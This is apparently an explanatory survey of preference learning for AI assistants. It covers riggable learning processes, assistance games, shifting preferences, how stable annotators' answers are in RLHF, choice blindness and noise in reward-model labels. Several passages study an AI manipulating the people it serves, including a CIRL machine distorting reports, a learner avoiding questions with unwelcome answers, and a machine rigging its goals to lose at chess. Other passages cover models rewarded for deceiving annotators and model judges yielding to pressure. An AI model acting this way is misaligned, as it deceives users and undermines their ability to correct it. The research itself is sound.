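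| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The career, whenever the parents disagree, though "banker" has a 50% chance either way |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The career, with certainty |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle row shows that the converse is false. When the parents disagree, no fact about the world settles the right career, yet the child can't raise the chance of hearing "banker". Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the middle row, that process needs rules like "if both parents would answer banker, the goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward". The two processes lead to the same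 behaviour, so the equivalence doesn't make an unriggable process any safer.

Even when a process is unriggable, the machine can have a reason to interfere with it. In one chess example, a coin decides whether the machine plays white or black, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it earns a point if the other side wins. A white win is the goal half the time with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the machine will swap the goals and then play to lose.

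A riggable learning process can even lead the learner to accept a certain loss. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, and that the child knows she will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from asking her and becoming a banker, and 1 point from asking the father and becoming a doctor. So it asks her, although becoming a banker without asking her would score a point more whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it is considering, while any riggable process would lead to such losses under some relabelling of its reward functions.

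They also tested learners on a small grid. The father stands one step from the start, and the mother stands two steps from it in the opposite direction. A pile of money and a stethoscope, which stand for the two careers, are each one step from the start, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard learner adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and splits its reward evenly between the careers if it hasn't asked. They compared it with a *counterfactual* learner, for which the right career is the one the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her.

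| Parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Score it gives itself | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
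| They agree, on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard learner can predict that both parents will say "doctor." It avoids the question because half the credit for the money is worth more than full credit for the stethoscope. A travel assistant with this flaw would avoid asking questions whenever it expected an inconvenient answer.

The counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a machine told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the machine on, the machine gains nothing by tampering. The designer must fully define such a rule in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. Armstrong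 and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the machine runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

For the two-part traveller, a designer could toss a coin to choose between the budget and arrival questions instead of letting the assistant choose. She then has a 50% chance of picking the cheap trip, and the assistant can't change that through the wording. The process is still influenceable in the sense of the middle row, because the answer depends on the coin rather than on any fact about her.

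### Does a shared reward remove the motive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues state that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward function, not on her feedback. They contrast this with RLHF, where a model can earn high ratings for unhelpful answers by fooling the annotators, which gives it an incentive to deceive or manipulate them. For this they cite work on language models by Lang and colleagues (2024) and Williams and colleagues (2025).

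A shared reward removes the incentive to fool the annotator into giving a high rating, but not every reason to deceive. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) construct a case in which a CIRL machine manipulates someone while pursuing exactly what she wants. She is equally likely to prefer each of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports her preference to the machine. Her report is accurate unless the machine manipulates her, in which case it moves up by one, with 2 wrapping around to 0. The machine then picks an option.

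The machine loses no information by manipulating her, because it knows the distortion and can undo it. When she answers "2", it can infer that she wants 1. This explains why nothing deters manipulation here, but not why the machine prefers it, since it can already give her exactly what she wants without manipulation, for an average payoff of 2/3. Carey and Everitt say that manipulation brings more than 2/3, so the extra must come from a payoff attached to manipulation itself.

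Manipulation is dangerous because it affects a second type of person differently. Carey and Everitt describe her as reporting accurately even when manipulated, but the best policy they give for her undoes a shift of two, so they seem to have meant that her report shifts by two. If the machine expects the wrong type, it misreads the report and the payoff falls to −2/3, worse than the 0 from shutting down. Asking honestly gives a payoff of 2/3 with both types.

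The larger the extra payoff from manipulation, the less sure the machine must be before it takes the risk. If manipulation earns 0.1 more than honest asking when the machine is right about the type, manipulation is the better choice once the machine is more than 93% sure. If the machine is only slightly more confident in one type than the other, the extra payoff must be about 1.3, twice what honest asking earns, for manipulation to be the better choice. The example shows that a CIRL machine can have a reason to manipulate, but for a small extra payoff it will do so only when it is very confident about how people react.

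If a person minds being manipulated, her reward function should include that, and by definition the machine in an assistance game would take it into account. But the machine has to learn how much she minds, and the house-builder learned the opposite from a person who didn't know that anyone was hiding anything. The claim by Laidlaw and colleagues holds for a machine that models the person accurately and whose manipulative actions bring no reward of their own. Their Minecraft assistant had little opportunity to deceive anyone because it could not send messages.

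Another remedy, called *indifference*, is to have the machine plan as if its actions could not affect the person's instructions. Carey and Everitt show that this can fail too, because a machine may manipulate someone to help with its ordinary task even if it gains nothing from changing her instructions. In their example, the person wants the machine to shut down half the time, and manipulation sometimes stops her from saying so. Machines using either of two versions of indifference manipulate her, and her average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the machine always shut down.

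They propose instead to restrict the machine to policies under which it always shuts down when told to, shutting it down never leaves the human worse off on average, and she always knows enough to ask for a shutdown when she should. These restrictions refer to her true reward function, which the machine would have to know or approximate. They also leave some manipulation possible. For example, a machine could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power.

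### When the preferences themselves move

Carroll and colleagues drop CIRL's assumption of a fixed θ in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They define a *dynamic-reward* decision problem, in which a person holds one of a family of reward functions, and which one they hold can change as the machine acts, much as the reader of Armstrong's post had suggested. The same event can then have different values under different reward functions. They conclude that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence in such settings.

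The traveller with the photographs shows why. Suppose she rates the cheap trip at 8 and business class at 3 before seeing them, and at 4 and 10 afterwards. By her earlier ratings, leaving her alone and booking the cheap trip is better (8 against 3), but by her later ratings, showing her the photographs and booking business class is better (10 against 4).

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises how Carroll and colleagues sort existing methods by the preferences they favour. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences people show in demonstrations, RLHF favours the later judgements people make after interacting with the system, and recommender systems favour whatever engages the user now. An assistant trained on the traveller's ratings at the end of the trip would have a reason to show her the photographs.

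Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. The photographs fail this test because her earlier self prefers the cheap trip. But many harmless policies also fail, and doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran regard some influence as unavoidable. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who left Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These experiments concern social media and measured mood and political attitudes. They show that a system can influence people without asking them anything, but not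 that it was trying to.

Their proposal therefore limits the influence. Let π be the assistant's policy and π₀ a *baseline*, a policy that stands for how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise. At each time t the designer measures

gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences at t under π and under π₀

and admits the policy only if the gap never exceeds one limit and the sum of the gaps over time stays within another, the "influence budget". Suppose the traveller's weight on comfort would have stayed at 0.30, and the assistant raises it by 0.02 a month. After six months the gap is 0.12 and the sum is 0.42. With a limit of 0.15 on the gap and a budget of 0.5, the policy passes for six months and fails in the seventh, when the sum reaches 0.56.

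The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on the gap as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps only the distance from the baseline, so a jump of 0.15 in a single day satisfies it as well as a slow drift of the same size. The formula also compares expected preferences, so an assistant that tossed a coin and pushed each user strongly toward comfort or equally strongly away from it could leave the average unchanged, and the measured gap would be zero. The same weakness lets the chess player swap its goals. A designer could fix it by comparing the distributions of preferences under each policy instead of their averages.

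A limit on changes in preferences also doesn't cover deception. The house-builder changed only what the person knew about the house, not what she wanted from one. Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that the system must not, on average, increase the factual errors that feed into her preferences. Hiding a crack would break this rule. They also treat the machine's actions separately from the way it presents information and frames options, and leave the presentation to designers and institutions. For the travel assistant, this would mean that people write the questions and the system decides only when to ask them.

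The hardest part is choosing the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, where the purpose is to change the student. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because help would then count as undue influence. The counterfactual learner on the grid has the same difficulty. It treats the mother's answer as correct only because its default policy was to ask her, and with a different default it would have treated the father's answer as correct.

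Constructed preferences make the baseline even harder to define. If the traveller has no view about her first long holiday with a new partner until something prompts her, what she would have wanted without the assistant depends on what else would have prompted her, such as a friend's advice or a booking site's default options. Each prompt would give a different baseline, so a designer who picks one also decides which of her possible preferences the assistant must leave alone.

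## Testing whether the answers are stable

An assistant can't know whether its user had a view about her long holiday before it asked, but it can ask again and see whether her answer is stable. Survey researchers have long used such checks, but people who build AI systems from human answers seldom do. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that studies collecting moral judgments for AI almost always survey each person once.

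### Four ways of asking again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adapt the survey researchers' checks to the ratings and comparisons that annotators give in RLHF. For the travel assistant, the tests would be:

- **Repeat the question later.** The assistant offers the 100-euro trip with two changes and the 350-euro direct flight again a week later, with other questions in between so that she doesn't answer from memory.
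- **Reword it.** The assistant asks which trip "suits you better" instead of which she "would rather have". Both versions must ask for the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" fail that condition, because one of them adds a criterion.
- **Reverse the order.** The direct flight comes first in the list. This exposes the hurried traveller who takes whatever is on top.
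- **Change the response format.** She gives each trip a mark out of 100 on separate screens, and the designer checks whether the trip she chose earlier gets the higher mark. The gamblers in Las Vegas failed a test of this kind. Adding "I don't know" as an answer is another such change. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it shifts survey results dramatically, which suggests that some people had been answering without a view.

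It's best to change one thing at a time when repeating a question. If the repeat comes a week later, in new words and with the list reversed, any of these changes could explain a different answer.

Asking people what influenced them cannot replace these tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave its position as a reason.

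An annotator's consistency score is the share of repeated items that she answers the same way each time. With two options, someone who answers at random scores about 50%. For ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

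Twenty repeats give only a rough score. Someone who really gives the same answer 85% of the time could score from about 70% to 100%. That is enough to catch most people who answer at random, but not to rank the careful ones.

### Separating noise from framing

Suppose 100 travellers answer the same question twice, a week apart, and 12 change their answers. Another 100 answer it first in the budget wording and a week later in the arrival wording, and 30 change their answers.

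| | Same wording both times | Budget wording, then arrival wording |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from cheap to direct | 6 | 25 |
| Switch from direct to cheap | 6 | 5 |
| All who switch | 12 | 30 |

The 12 switches in the first group measure noise. Changing the wording produced 18 more, a difference that would arise by chance in about one experiment in 500. The direction of the switches is even stronger evidence that the wording matters. If the 30 people who switched when the wording changed had done so at random, at least 25 of them would have switched in the same direction only about once in 3,000 experiments.

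Noise moves about as many people one way as the other. Five people switched against the new wording, so about five of the 25 who switched toward it would probably have switched anyway. That leaves about 20 who followed the wording. The estimated 10 switches due to noise, five in each direction, are close to the 12 in the other group.

A designer needs both the number of switches and their direction. If 15 people had switched each way, the share choosing the direct flight would have stayed the same, even though the wording had affected some people. An experiment that shows each wording to a different group, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem, can detect only the net shift, in this case 20 points.

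The assistant can also use the same-wording group to estimate β, which it would otherwise have to assume. Under the noisily rational formula, a person who picks her preferred trip with probability p contradicts herself with probability 2 × p × (1 − p). If she contradicts herself 12% of the time, p is about 0.94, and a reward gap of 5 points between the trips gives a β of about 0.54.

That calculation treats all 100 people as equally reliable. The same 12 switches could come from 76 people who never change their answer and 24 who choose at random each time. Asking four times would help to tell the two cases apart, because about 2 of 100 equally reliable people would split their answers two and two, compared with 9 in the mixed group. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer that someone gives without having a view a *non-attitude*, a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964,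 Converse found that on some political issues, people's answers to the same question asked months apart were close to random.

### The same kidney question up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two smaller experiments that preceded the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of fictional patients, and the same six pairs appeared in every session in a new layout. Three of the six were meant to be clear cases and three to be controversial. In the second experiment, the repeated pairs appeared twice per session, so some participants judged each one 20 times.

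Stability here means the share of times that a person chose the patient she chose more often. Its minimum is therefore 50%.

| | Experiment 1 (19 people) | Experiment 2 (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 99.0% to 99.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial pairs | 89.7% to 95.3% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

With a stability of 86%, and given the spread between participants, two answers by the same person to one of the controversial pairs in the second experiment would differ about 17% to 20% of the time. That is more contradiction than readers might expect from the 86% figure. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

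Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. On each controversial pair, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. A window also asked them to confirm every choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found for unstable answers is that the two patients were close in value to the person choosing. They estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave to facts such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and used the weights to score the patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability), as the noisily rational formula predicts. Someone who is indifferent between two patients may also choose differently each time while applying the same rule.

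To find the point at which a person switches from one option to the other, a machine that chooses its questions has to ask about options near that point, where her answers are least reliable. The information-gain rule partly accounts for noisy answers, but only if the machine's estimate of β is right.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the modelling, because models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule still agreed on only 89%.

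Both experiments were small, with 30 people recruited for the first and 82 for the second, and many dropped out. Most participants were in the United States, and none had a stake in the decisions. The experimenters never changed the wording, and as in the larger study, their figures combine the effects of time and order. Other moral questions give similar results, though. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgment on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, as in the trolley problem.

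In the larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Pure noise would produce as much disagreement after one day as after a week, so some people's way of deciding must have drifted. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without an obvious pattern. Models trained on people with unstable answers made 5% to 16% more errors predicting their choices. When both a person's answers and the rule they implied were unstable, the errors also grew over time. A designer who repeats questions only within one session would miss this drift.

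### Four kinds of answer

For a chat assistant, the equivalent of the kidney test is to have someone rate the same reply twice. This happened by accident in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical replies from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four kinds.

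| Kind of answer | What produces it | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person judges by whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
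| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts don't measure how common each kind is among ratings in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether the content gave anybody a reason to prefer one score to another, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

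Their broader estimate for PRISM is that 20% of pairs of ratings of near-identical material (136 of 683) were at least 15 points apart. But in about half of those 136 pairs, the two replies were not identical, so some raters may have liked one reply better.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that many judgments in human feedback reflect genuine preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better than the other. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning. They expect a genuine preference to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with her related views.

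A machine can pass these tests without having learned what its designer intended. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always takes it to mean "comforting". If they disagree, it may be because they interpret the word differently, not because they have different values. To detect this, a designer has to interview people about how they read the question, or compare how different groups respond to it.

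### Harm ratings under two wordings

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording.

| Pair of requests | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
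| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Overall, people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other.

The two technical pairs produced about the same share of large changes, but the average shifted only for the reactor pair, by about 15 points. For the security pair, people's changes nearly cancelled out, as if 15 travellers had switched each way. That could be noise, or the wording could affect different people differently. We can't tell which from PluriHarms because nobody rated the same request twice in the same words, so the table has an equivalent of the 30 switches in the traveller example but not of the 12.

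The reactor requests may not be equivalent, either. One tells the operator to ignore alarms and the other to suppress automatic shutdown, and a reader could reasonably think one is worse than the other. A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of reworded requests. The average shift between wordings was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for only one pair (p = 0.025, which is borderline for two tests). About 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an average of 17.7 would require those two to have moved across much of the scale, or nearly everyone else to have moved almost 15 points in the same direction. The survey also never repeated a request in the same words, and Ghafouri and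 colleagues say they did not design it as a controlled experiment.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who gives 95 to every request about cruelty to animals will tend to count as more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild cases from graphic ones, though the second person may be the more careful reader.

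By this measure, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half therefore raises the ratings and pushes some borderline requests over the threshold of 50. In the appendix's simulations with panels of five annotators, drawing panels from the more consistent half instead of from everyone changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the dataset has 150 requests, 18.6% corresponds to the two counts added together, and removing the inconsistent annotators alone would change only about 11%. Either way, the choice of annotators affects the verdict. This doesn't show that the excluded annotators' answers were unstable, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would improve a trained model.

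Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, education, politics and the other traits they examined hardly predicted how inconsistent an annotator would be, so a designer can't screen people in advance.

### When people don't notice that their answer has changed

A simpler check would be to show people their answers and ask whether the answers are right. Experiments on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for the option they rejected, suggest that this check is weak. In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had turned down. They missed 87% of the swaps.

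Wu used the same method in an RLHF task. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. After some choices, the next page showed a single reply, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. In four of the 20 comparisons, this was the reply they had rejected. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91% (margin of error 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

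Their written reasons show that many of them had not actually adopted the other reply as their choice:

- In 42 cases (21%), the reasons fitted the swapped reply. One participant had chosen a reply linking the name "morning star" to Venus, and then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet.
- In 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the reply that the person had originally chosen.
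- In 71 cases (35.5%), the reasons were too vague to fit either reply.

Wu's experiment doesn't measure how often annotators' labels are wrong, because the replies were swapped after participants chose, and ordinary annotation has no swaps. It also doesn't show how many people would have chosen differently if asked again, which Wu leaves to future work. The swaps were hard to notice because participants saw only one reply on the page that asked for reasons, while professional annotators often see both. Having to write a reason may also have changed how often participants objected. Wu used language models to classify the written reasons, with a manual check of the classification by content.

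The result is still a reason for the travel assistant not to rely on confirmation. If it misrecords her choice and then asks, "You preferred the direct flight, is that right?", she may well say yes. Offering the two trips again is a better check. The result also makes the confirmation window in the kidney experiment weaker evidence that people rarely chose the wrong patient by mistake.

Replacing the people with language models, as some developers do, brings similar problems. Wu had fifteen models from eight companies choose between replies, then calmly told each one that it had chosen the other. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the models could see their first answer, including their reasons. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim much more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5%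 to 51.7%.

Open pressure changed the answers of nearly all the models. Wu correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched in 91% of trials. That figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a designer who uses a model as a judge should test its answers in the same four ways as a person's.

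### How much label noise a reward model hides

In RLHF, the answers train a *reward model*, a network that learns to score the replies people chose higher than those they rejected. To find out how much damage unreliable answers do, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

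The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen reply scores higher, hardly changed at first. For the smaller model it fell as follows:

| Share of labels reversed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
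| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The noisily rational formula explains why the two measures give different results. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B. With β = 1, the formula gives A a lead of 2.2 points. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins only 77% of the comparisons, and its lead falls to 1.2. A is still ahead, so accuracy stays the same even though the lead is nearly halved.

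A smaller gap is the right response to noisier data and does no harm by itself. The danger is that a designer who checks only accuracy won't notice the noise. In another test, a language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model picked the best. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random reply. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the picks were no better than random replies. Yet the reward model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores the more replies it had to choose from.

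Wu found that reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when the reversed pairs were the closest ones than when they were the clearest. This is surprising because the formula already gives the two options in a close pair nearly equal odds, so reversing the label should teach the model little that is false. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. If other experiments confirm this, the kidney results become more worrying for RLHF, since people were least stable on close calls.

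Wu's percentages aren't thresholds for acceptable human error. The original labels already contained noise, which Wu puts at 10% to 15%, and the reversals added to it. Developers typically use reward models several times larger than Wu's, and the larger of Wu's two models tolerated more noise. Wu also didn't run the full RLHF process, in which a language model trains against the reward model. Most of the reversals were random, whereas a frame would push many labels in the same direction, which could make the reward model rank A and B in the wrong order.

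### What people believe about the machine

Before blaming an inconsistency on wording, a designer also needs to hold constant how capable people think the machine is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's comparisons depend on this belief. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, and much worse if it doesn't.

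Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but in one video of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error. Before the comparisons, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. The people who had seen it crash preferred the cautious driving more often than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident.

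A video of a crash gives people information about the car, so it isn't a frame in the strict sense. Someone who wants to arrive quickly and safely can prefer the fast video after watching good driving and the slow one after watching a crash, without changing what she wants. An assistant that recorded only her choices would infer two different reward functions.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the machine made random moves and how often the person supplying the comparisons thought it did. Training generally worked best when the person's belief was accurate. The exception was a machine that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the person assumed it never moved at random. The researchers suggest telling people about a machine's limits, or showing them its current behaviour, before asking for comparisons. A designer who repeats a question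 a month later should also check whether the user's opinion of the assistant's competence has changed.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments compared equivalent wordings by having a learner that chooses its own questions ask real people. Dandekar and colleagues used random pairs and did not train a car on the answers. The closest robot study, by Merker and colleagues, compared questions with and without a message about what to judge. It tested whether the message helped the robot learn, but did not test whether two equally good wordings would lead it to the same reward function.

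A direct test could divide people into four groups and have each person use the travel assistant in two sessions a week apart. One group gets the budget wording both times, and another gets the arrival wording both times. The third group gets the budget wording first and the arrival wording second, and the fourth gets them in the reverse order. In each session, the assistant starts from the same prior and chooses 15 questions by information gain. At the end, the experimenter records the weights it has learned for price and changes, and which trip it would book from a fixed list of ten.

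The main result would be how often the booking changes between sessions. If it changes equally often in groups that keep their wording and groups that switch, the wording has made no measurable difference to what the assistant does. If it changes more often in the groups that switch, and mostly in the same direction, the assistant has learned the framing of the question.

Four more groups could go through the same sessions with a fixed list of questions, to test whether letting the assistant choose its questions makes the effect of the wording worse. It could, if a few early answers in the budget wording led the assistant to stop asking anything that might prove it wrong, as happened with the machine that never offered option A to the person with circular preferences.

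Some participants should receive the trip the assistant books for them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. All groups should read the same description of what the assistant can do.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 30%, the test would need about 76 participants in each condition. Detecting a difference between 12% and 18% would take about 550 in each. The experimenter would also have to recruit many more than that, since only 404 of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger kidney study gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

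## Telling a preference from a bias

A traveller can give the same answer when an assistant repeats, rewords and reorders its question, and the answer can still misrepresent what she wants. Those tests detect answers that change, but a bias that pushes her the same way every time produces answers as stable as a real preference would.

### Giving up without a hint

In the mathematical puzzle from the 2016 discussions of CIRL, a person gives up because she needs a hint. A machine that assumes she could have solved it alone infers that she doesn't want the solution.

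The example has no numbers, so suppose the solution is worth 10 points to her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and working on the puzzle costs 2 points. With β = 0.5, the noisily rational formula implies that someone who wants the solution and can find it has only a 2% chance of giving up, while someone who doesn't want it has a 73% chance. A machine that starts out 50% sure she wants the solution therefore drops to about 2% after she gives up once and below 0.1% after she gives up a second time, so repeating the question makes it more certain of its mistake.

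If the answer model includes her limitation, she gives up whether or not she wants the solution, so giving up is no evidence either way and the machine's belief stays at 50%. If a hint deducts 1 point and lets her finish the puzzle, offering it is worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points, and what she does with the hint shows what she wanted.

That repair depends on the designer knowing what she can't do. More often the machine has to infer both a person's wishes and her shortcomings from the same behaviour, which is impossible in general.

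### One choice, opposite rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, carelessness and bias. A pair fits her if the planner, given the reward function, produces her actual behaviour.

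Many pairs fit. In the table, three travellers all book the cheap trip from the first flight example.

| Planner | Reward of cheap trip | Reward of direct trip | What she books | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | 8 | 3 | Cheap | Cheap |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −8 | −3 | Cheap | Direct |
| Indifferent: takes the cheap trip whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Cheap | Either |

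Watching more bookings doesn't help, because the rational and anti-rational travellers would make the same choice about any trip they were offered. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

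The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity. It multiplies β by the reward, so a person with β = −0.5 and rewards of −8 and −3 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 0.5 and rewards of 8 and 3. Designers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. This amounts to a sensible assumption, not derived from the data, that people do better than chance at getting what they want.

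### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually handle this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Simplicity does little to rule out the anti-rational traveller, even though nobody seriously believes in her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the rational traveller into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function, so the two programs have almost the same length.

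Other absurd pairs are probably shorter than the true one. Any pair that fits reproduces the person's behaviour when the planner is run on the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The indifferent planner adds almost nothing to the length of that description, and neither does a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Under this last pair, she has never made a mistake and wanted to miss every flight she missed.

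A sensible pair has to include more than an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. Separating preference from bias here requires specifying how strong the influence was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this part qualitatively and state it as a conjecture. They prove their results about the absurd pairs, but the proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the right answer is short.

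Asking the person which of her choices were mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because her answers may be biased too. People disagree about what counts as rational in gambling problems, and in a study by Slovic and Tversky some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

The ambiguity can arise even when the person is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are opposites, and both explain the call.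 One could try to tell them apart by examining how she reached the decision, or by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but both methods rely on assumptions about what her thoughts or actions mean.

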